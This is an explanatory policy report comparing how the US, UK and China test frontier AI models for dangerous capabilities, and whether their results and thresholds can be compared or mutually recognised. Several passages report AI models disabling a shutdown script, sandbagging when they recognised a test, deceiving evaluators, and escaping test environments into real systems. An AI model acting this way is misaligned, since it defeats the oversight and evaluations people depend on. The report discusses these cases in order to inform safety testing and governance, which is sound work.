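# Comparing AI safety tests and sharing dangerous-capability limits among the United States, the United Kingdom and China

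## What the tests, thresholds and forms of recognition are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. Governments and companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and China test such models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone to make a biological weapon. These tests are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations. The British government runs its tests through the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until October 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the White House's term for AI. Work the center published before the change carries the more familiar name CAISI. Until 2025 both bodies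 had "Safety Institute" in their names.

A test result from one country may mean little in another, because testers choose different tasks and governments set different limits. This raises the questions of whether the three countries can compare and rely on each other's results, and whether they could agree on how much dangerous capability is too much.

### From Bletchley to the network of institutes

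Both questions go back to the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and put evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing on their agenda. They left each country free to classify risks under its own laws, and promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network.

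A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and several AI companies met the next day to discuss testing. China did not take part. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to work towards shared methods and, where safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. They looked to governments with "aligned interests" for the tests themselves.

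At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of government testing institutes with ten members. China was not among them, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and China is still not a member. The United States and China have a separate intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which their leaders agreed to in May 2026.

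### One model, one test

Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron, and a government institute wants to know what a hacker could do with it. Heron and its scores are invented, but the tasks are real and the procedure follows UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The testers begin with a risk model, which describes how an ability could lead to harm. They use it to ask whether Heron, without human help, could take over the rest of a small company's network once an attacker has a foothold in it. The wording of this question determines whom the testers must imitate. If they were worried about an inexperienced criminal, they would have to write prompts as a beginner would.

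In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a piece of data, the flag, hidden in a target computer system, so a computer can score the attempt. These challenges test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion combines dozens of steps, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a planned route of attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. For biological and chemical risks, testers may instead run an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

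Then the testers try to draw out Heron's full abilities, which is called elicitation. They refine the prompts, connect the model to software tools, sometimes train it further on similar problems, and get around the safeguards that would make it refuse. They also decide how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it may use. When UK AISI raised the limit on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore reflect a low token limit. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the testers tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

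Heron gets ten attempts at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens each. It finishes the attack twice and completes 19 steps on average. The testers need a human or machine baseline to interpret those numbers. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished the same range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Heron seems to fall between them. But with only ten attempts, two successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A score also applies only to the version of the model tested. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts.

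The testers then compare the score with a threshold, which they or the company should have set beforehand. If the threshold is one unaided success in ten attempts, Heron has crossed it. If the threshold is success in half of all attempts, Heron's score falls short, although its true success rate could be that high, given the statistical uncertainty.

The last step is to decide what to do, which the test result alone does not determine. The company might delay the release, add safeguards, restrict Heron to vetted customers or ask for a longer examination by human experts. Whoever decides has to account for the range's limits. The range has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so success shows that Heron can attack small, weakly defended networks, but not how it would do against a well-defended one. AISI itself thinks the science is too young for a test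 to certify that a model is safe.

### Four kinds of limit

The limit that Heron crossed is a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that triggers a safeguard, a review or a halt. A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, and judging it requires considering ability, safeguards and release conditions together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest this form for a risk threshold: the likelihood that cybercriminals using a system cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries use specific figures. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per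 plant-year counts as unacceptable.

A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold, or the reverse. Heron might exceed the capability threshold but pose little risk if only a few security firms can use it, while a weaker model might pose more risk if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better grounded in principle, but they think risk is much harder to measure reliably. They advise companies to decide first how much risk is tolerable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

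At the Seoul summit, 16 developers promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, but according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the definitions in use remain largely qualitative or based on capability. Vague wording is a bigger obstacle between governments than inside one company. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that thresholds should lead several evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on a model.

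A red line is a behaviour, use or ability that the parties agree to forbid whatever the benefit. An example would be "No AI system may attack a hospital's computers". A red line doesn't need a scale of ability, but the parties need a way to tell whether anyone has crossed it.

A legal duty exists only where a law creates it. Releasing Heron in breach of the company's own published policy would be illegal only if a statute made that policy binding. A legal duty also need not depend on a model's dangerous abilities. For example, the EU's AI Act imposes stricter requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a figure the company can calculate before anyone tests the model.

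### Five levels of interoperability

Interoperability, in regulation, is the degree to which different countries' systems can work together. For AI tests it helps to distinguish five levels.

1. Shared vocabulary, where each side knows what the other's terms mean. American and Chinese experts have drawn up parallel glossaries of AI terms, the American one appearing as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).
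2. Shared method, where testers follow the same procedure. The International Network's members completed their first common guidance for evaluators in July 2026, as reported in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
3. Comparable results, where a difference between two scores reflects the models and not the testing. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two Chinese models attempted The Last Ones under the same token limit, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average against step 11 for GLM-5.2.
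4. Acceptance of another country's results, where a government uses a foreign test instead of repeating it. Under a system run by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, 38 member countries and seven others accept chemical safety tests done in any one of them.
5. Acceptance of another country's decisions, where a foreign approval counts as one's own. Britain accepts some Australian certificates for medical devices without further review, an example in IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a guide from an international forum of regulators.

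In discussions of testing, "mutual recognition" usually means that countries accept each other's test results without repeating the tests, but the medical-device regulators use "recognition" only for accepting another regulator's decision. They call it "reliance" when a regulator gives weight to a foreign assessment but still decides for itself.

Each level can exist without the next. The glossaries, for example, provide vocabulary without a method. The Chinese partner was Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides exchanged 20 risk terms and then each wrote its own definitions for nine of them. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as one of permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's population, or the loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment. Neither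 that figure nor a definition of "loss of control" specifies what test to run. Even the vocabulary is only partly shared, because each side can read the other's definitions but has not adopted them.

Two institutes can use the same method and still get results that aren't comparable. For example, they could follow the same guidance on prompts, scoring and record-keeping, but one could allow 10 million tokens and the other 100 million. Even if two governments had comparable results, each could still insist on running every test itself. In 2023 the governments in the Bletchley testing session planned to share results, but they expressly preserved each country's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models in use there.

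Singapore shortens its review of a medical device if a regulator it trusts has already approved it, but it can still ask for more information and makes the final decision. This kind of recognition is probably the most that rival governments could consider for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group of experts with a co-lead from Cambridge, notes that different benchmarks and red-team tasks may lead to different conclusions about the same model. It proposes starting with exchanging methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. The proposal doesn't commit any government, but it puts recognition on a Chinese-led agenda as the last step in a long process.

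### Why the three might want this, and why they might not

Duplicated testing costs money. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a company that must prove its product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions. If governments used the same metrics, each could still choose its own tolerance for risk, as governments do with cars and aircraft. The OECD estimates that its chemicals system saves around €410 million a year. AI may not produce similar savings, because models, unlike chemicals, often change after they are tested.

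Models also cross borders more easily than chemicals do. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, planned to release it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. No government can recall a downloaded copy. Four days before the deadline for that release, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Other countries also cannot count on a long delay before open-weight models catch up with the best models. In 2025 open-weight models trailed by six to ten months in UK AISI's cyber tests. By July 2026 UK AISI had measured a narrower gap, though it cautioned that the newest leading models had since jumped ahead.

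Governments also fear a race. A government that holds back a dangerous model wants some assurance that its rival would hold back an equally capable one. Comparable tests would not make either government willing to stop, but without them neither could tell whether the other had stopped at the same point.

However, governments have reasons to keep tests secret. A good cyber or biological test contains a fairly precise account of how to do harm, and UK AISI notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. Even within the International Network, Canada's institute would withhold weapons-related and cyber datasets, although it argues for as much transparency as possible. A government has still more reason to withhold them from a country it regards as a possible attacker.

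The testing institutions' assigned tasks also reflect national rivalry. Before the change of name, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, listed among CAISI's tasks assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international AI competition. A Chinese developer therefore has reason to wonder whether CAISI would test its model to measure safety or to track China's progress, and an American developer could ask the same about a Chinese tester.

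Governments also worry about losing control of their own rules, a concern the medical-device industry has faced for years. *Reg Reliance Report 2026* (2026), from APACMed, an industry association with an interest in faster approvals, records fears that relying on foreign regulators dilutes national decision-making, even where the arrangements explicitly leave the final decision with the home country. A test of whether a model can take over a computer network bears directly on national security, which medical devices seldom do.

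## Who tests AI models in each country, and with what legal force

US and UK government testers look for dangers such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, but they depend on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release. Chinese regulators can keep an AI service off the public market, but the tests they require mainly cover what the service says in its answers. A government that receives a test result from abroad therefore needs to know who ran the test, which models the testers cover, when they test, which dangers they look for, and what legal consequences a bad result has.

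### The American testing center

CAISSI is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST has also directed it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international standards. The center can compare methods with Britain under these instructions, but it would struggle to endorse an arrangement that let a foreign test delay an American product.

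In May 2026 the center, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators can examine models before and after public release. By then they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

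OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that, with the three new agreements, all five developers it counts as major American frontier labs were taking part. A bad result has no automatic legal consequence for any of them. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so each company decides what to fix and whether to delay a release.

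The center had no permanent legal standing in May 2026 because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. It has had three names since 2023. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that this was because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. A foreign partner that relied on the center's results would also depend on each administration to keep the center running in much the same form.

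CAISI does not need a developer's agreement to test an open-weight model. It assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026. American developers that cooperate therefore face government tests before release, while Chinese developers usually face them after the weights are public. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because the joint British and American assessment came out shortly before the planned release of its weights.

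CAISSI also writes guidance, which is voluntary too. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it invited public comment on a draft about measuring uplift. In October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) issued ten practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover AI agents that act without instruction and undermine the operator's controls. Under the practices, developers should confirm that they have contained such an agent before it resumes work, and should notify the government.

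### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump opened a separate channel for testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions cover only cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.

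A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The scheme could give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool.

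Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the scheme as government scrutiny before public release. But the order's 30 days of government access come before the release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than the public release. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, plans to release it to selected banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered one week would still be within the terms. The order sets no separate period for a model that goes straight to the public.

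The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. A high score therefore mainly brings a model within the voluntary arrangement for early access and does not block its release. Federal rules were stricter in the past. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

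The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Unless US officials privately share the threshold for covered models, British and Chinese officials cannot tell whether a model's score on their own tests would meet it.

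In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The order gives several agencies a part in designing the process, but they all belong to the executive branch, and the director doesn't have to follow their advice. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would make the American verdict more credible at home, but foreign governments would gain little from it if the benchmarks stayed classified.

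### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

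The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and try to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check whether this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

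External auditors under the Accord assess whether a company's controls work and need not measure what the model can do. An auditor could approve Heron's monitoring system without running Heron on a cyber range, and a British tester would learn nothing about Heron's score from that approval. Even when auditors do run capability tests, their results may not match because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards.

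The White House and the companies set dates when they met on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

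A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the signatories accepted that legislation might eventually make sense. Trump has also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities by the start of February 2027, just after the companies' second deadline.

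### What California and New York require

The binding American duties come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must each publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful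 human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

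SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable, but it doesn't require a government test or set a score that a model must stay below. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model that finishes a cyber range in at least one of ten attempts. Heron finished in two, so releasing it without the safeguards would break California law. The attorney general could then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer. If the developer had instead set its threshold at half of all attempts, the same release would comply with its framework. The same test result can therefore have different legal consequences for different companies, even within one state.

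New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws face political pressure from Washington, where the president signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

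In early December 2026, three major federal proposals were before Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

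### Britain's institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they directed it towards serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also studies whether models could escape human control and whether developers' safeguards withstand attack. It therefore covers a wider range of dangers than CAISI's published focus does.

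No statute gives AISI a right of access to AI models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cooperate with it by agreement, and some have let it test models before release. Microsoft announced agreements with both AISI and CAISI in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Like CAISI, AISI can test open-weight models without permission.

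If AISI finds that a model could take over a company's network, it can tell the developer, inform ministers and publish its findings, but it is not a regulator and cannot order the developer to delay release. This may make companies more open, since they have less reason to hide a model's worst behaviour from testers who cannot punish them. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can give testers less time or a restricted version of the model, or refuse access altogether.

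The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Britain still had no such law in December 2026. Existing regulators apply the law in their own fields, so the Information Commissioner's Office can act on the misuse of personal data and Ofcom on illegal content online. None of them has a duty to check whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. In 2026 another company began cooperating with AISI, and AISI and CAISI assessed a leading Chinese model, but neither gave AISI legal power over developers.

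### China's binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other government bodies. The measures have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use it without offering a public service are exempt. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The CAC had recorded 346 generative AI services through this system by March 2025.

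TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024) turned this assessment into a test with pass marks. The provider, or a third party it hires, assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The document also lists longer-term dangers that providers should pay attention to, including deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them. TC260's requirements have since become the basis of a national standard.

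If Heron's developer wanted to offer it as a chatbot in China, Heron could fail because of its political answers. Its two successful attacks on The Last Ones would not count toward the pass marks. A Chinese approval is therefore legal evidence, but of something different from what UK AISI and CAISI test.

Chinese regulators have stronger powers than their American and British counterparts once a service falls under the Interim Measures. They can inspect it and require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that some duties apply before launch and that regulators can look back at how the company trained the model. However, no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access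 to an AI laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such access in the United States, where the law does not require it either.

This system has a gap for open-weight models. Zhao points out that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A Chinese company that runs a chatbot must follow the rules for the chatbot, but it might be able to publish the underlying model for download without the same assessment. Chinese law may therefore require the least testing for the models most likely to reach American and British users.

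An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specify a test. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, three government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard included tests for loss of control, it would make part of frontier testing legally binding.

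### Framework 3.0

China is much closer to the United States and the United Kingdom in how it officially describes frontier dangers than in its binding tests. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may obtain system privileges without permission, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse. Some models broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. The American incident practices of October 2026 address much the same problem, so both governments now have separate official guidance on it.

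The resemblance is limited, because TC260 also lists as a safety risk the export controls that "individual countries" use to cut off supplies of chips and software, a fairly clear reference to American policy. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, notes that TC260's document also covers ideological security, information cocoons and threats to cultural diversity. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to test for "AI safety risks" but mean quite different programmes. A narrower phrase, such as "deceiving an evaluator", would leave less room for misunderstanding.

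TC260 wrote Framework 3.0 with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's notice of its publication on 14 September, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is official but not binding. Zhao explains that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training, but a developer that doesn't do so is not breaking the law by that omission alone. OhmyNews describes a path from the framework to national standards, then to rules for particular industries and finally to company practice. TC260's requirements for generative AI also went from technical document to national standard, so foreign governments have reason to watch which parts of Framework 3.0 become standards.

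### Chinese testing bodies and company promises

China has no single equivalent of AISI or CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University, that acts as a counterpart to foreign AI institutes. Foreign officials can talk to it, but it cannot compel a developer to submit a model.

Several of those bodies do run tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, develops benchmarks and standards with companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does the work that most resembles AISI's. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers tested models for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic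 deception, self-replication and collusion between models. For each risk, they considered where a model would operate, who or what would pose the threat, and which ability would make the harm possible. The laboratory has also proposed its own thresholds. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) also researches and evaluates frontier risks, with support from the city's government. Although its name resembles AISI's, it is a municipal initiative and does not represent the national government.

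None of these institutes can block a release based on a dangerous-capability test. They can test open-weight models freely, and other models through public access or with the developer's help. A bad result may influence the CAC or a standards committee, but no published rule requires either to act on it.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in which CAICT has a leading role. They promised to test models for safety before release, maintain safety teams and be more open about their safety measures. The commitments resemble those made at the Seoul summit, but don't require each company to define a level of risk at which it would stop. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed the Seoul commitments.

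Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other five ran no tests or kept their results private. California law requires large developers to publish summaries of such results, whereas Chinese developers that report dangerous-capability results do so voluntarily.

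### Tests as part of emergency planning

One proposal would add these tests to China's existing legal system for disaster response. That system covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, and the national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI among the risks to monitor. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, observe that China has not yet worked out what prevention and warning would involve for advanced AI. They suggest borrowing from frontier developers' safety policies, which combine pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities with measures the company has planned for each level of capability.

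Under such a system, Heron's developer would run the cyber range before release. If the model scored above a given level, the developer would have to apply the safeguards planned for that level and might have to alert the authorities. The plan would appeal to Beijing because officials already know how graded warnings work and would not have to copy a foreign regulator. The levels would be hard to set because, unlike a flood gauge that tracks rising water, a capability test measures only what someone might do with a model. The proposal comes from academics, and the government has not adopted it.

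### Which results have legal effect abroad

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISSI; the NSA and other agencies under the June order; developers and outside evaluators | AISI; developers and outside evaluators | Service providers or third parties for the required assessment; CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI for research and voluntary tests |
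| Which models | Frontier models by agreement; open-weight models, including Chinese ones | Frontier models by agreement; open-weight models, including Chinese ones | Public generative AI services by law; other models voluntarily |
| When | Before and after release by agreement; under the June order, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release, as agreed | Before launch for services that need an assessment, with later inspections; no fixed time for frontier tests |
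| Which dangers | Cyber, biological and chemical at CAISSI; cyber only under the June order; catastrophic risks under California law | Cyber, chemical and biological, criminal misuse, loss of control, weak safeguards | Mainly harmful or illegal content in the required test; frontier dangers in guidance and research |
| Legal result of a bad score | No federal bar on release; in California, disclosure duties and penalties for breaking the company's own framework | None specific to frontier AI | A service can fail its assessment or face suspension; no automatic result from a frontier test |

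Today, a test result from one of the three countries has no direct legal effect in the other two. A warning from America's CAISI creates no legal duty in Britain or China, and a warning from Britain's AISI creates none in China or under American federal law. A Chinese security assessment does not count as a safety test in America or Britain, and a good result on an American or British test does not exempt a company from China's assessment.

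A British test result could still have indirect legal effect in California. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and it penalizes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's published framework promised to delay any model that AISI found able to take over a network, ignoring such a finding could break California law. The obligation would come from the company's promise, so the company could weaken it by publishing a revised framework and explaining the change. A Chinese institute's finding could in theory have the same effect if an American developer named that institute in its framework.

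The US Commerce Department can restrict transactions in Chinese information technology that it judges a threat to national security, and China's CAC can have foreign AI services blocked if they violate Chinese rules. Either government could cite a foreign test as evidence when using these powers, but no law requires it to.

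## What must match before two test results can be compared

A government that wants to cite a foreign test needs to know whether its own testers would have got the same score. A score depends on both the model and the testers' choices, some of which can change it by more than 20 percentage points. Two results are comparable only if the testers matched these choices or know how much each choice affects the score.

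### The model and its safeguards

Two institutes can test different models under the same name. UK AISI, for example, tested two versions of Mythos Preview and got a better result on The Last Ones from the newer one. Each version had only ten attempts, so chance could explain part of the difference. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was also the first model to finish both of the institute's cyber ranges.

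An open-weight model has fixed parameters, but testers still choose how to run it. Many operators store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory, which can weaken the model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran an 8-bit version on its own servers because Z.ai seemed to offer customers the same version. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It warned that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

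Safeguards also affect capability scores. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters around the model. CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those filters off but left the trained refusals in place. Graders usually count a refusal as a failure, so a model tested with its filters on may score low on tasks it could do. When testers run an open-weight model themselves, it has no such filters unless they add them. If an institute tested an American model with its filters on and a Chinese open-weight model without any, the Chinese model could look more dangerous relative to the American one than it is.

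### The tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on the same 642 programming tasks, with three sets of tools. The choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model for 2.7% and the tools for 0.3%. Two institutes that use different tasks can therefore easily get different scores for the same model. If they draw tasks at random from one pool, the difference shrinks as they add tasks. If one institute's pool is harder, adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of the difference but does not remove it.

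The choice of benchmarks changed how DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, compared with American models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it roughly matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its own set of benchmarks in advance and found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek's model saw public questions in training, but the scores alone don't prove this, since the two tests also measure different skills.

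Tasks can also be too easy to show which model is stronger, because two models that both score near 100% look equal even if one is much better. The longest task in UK AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost every time, so UK AISI could put only a very uncertain upper limit on their ability.

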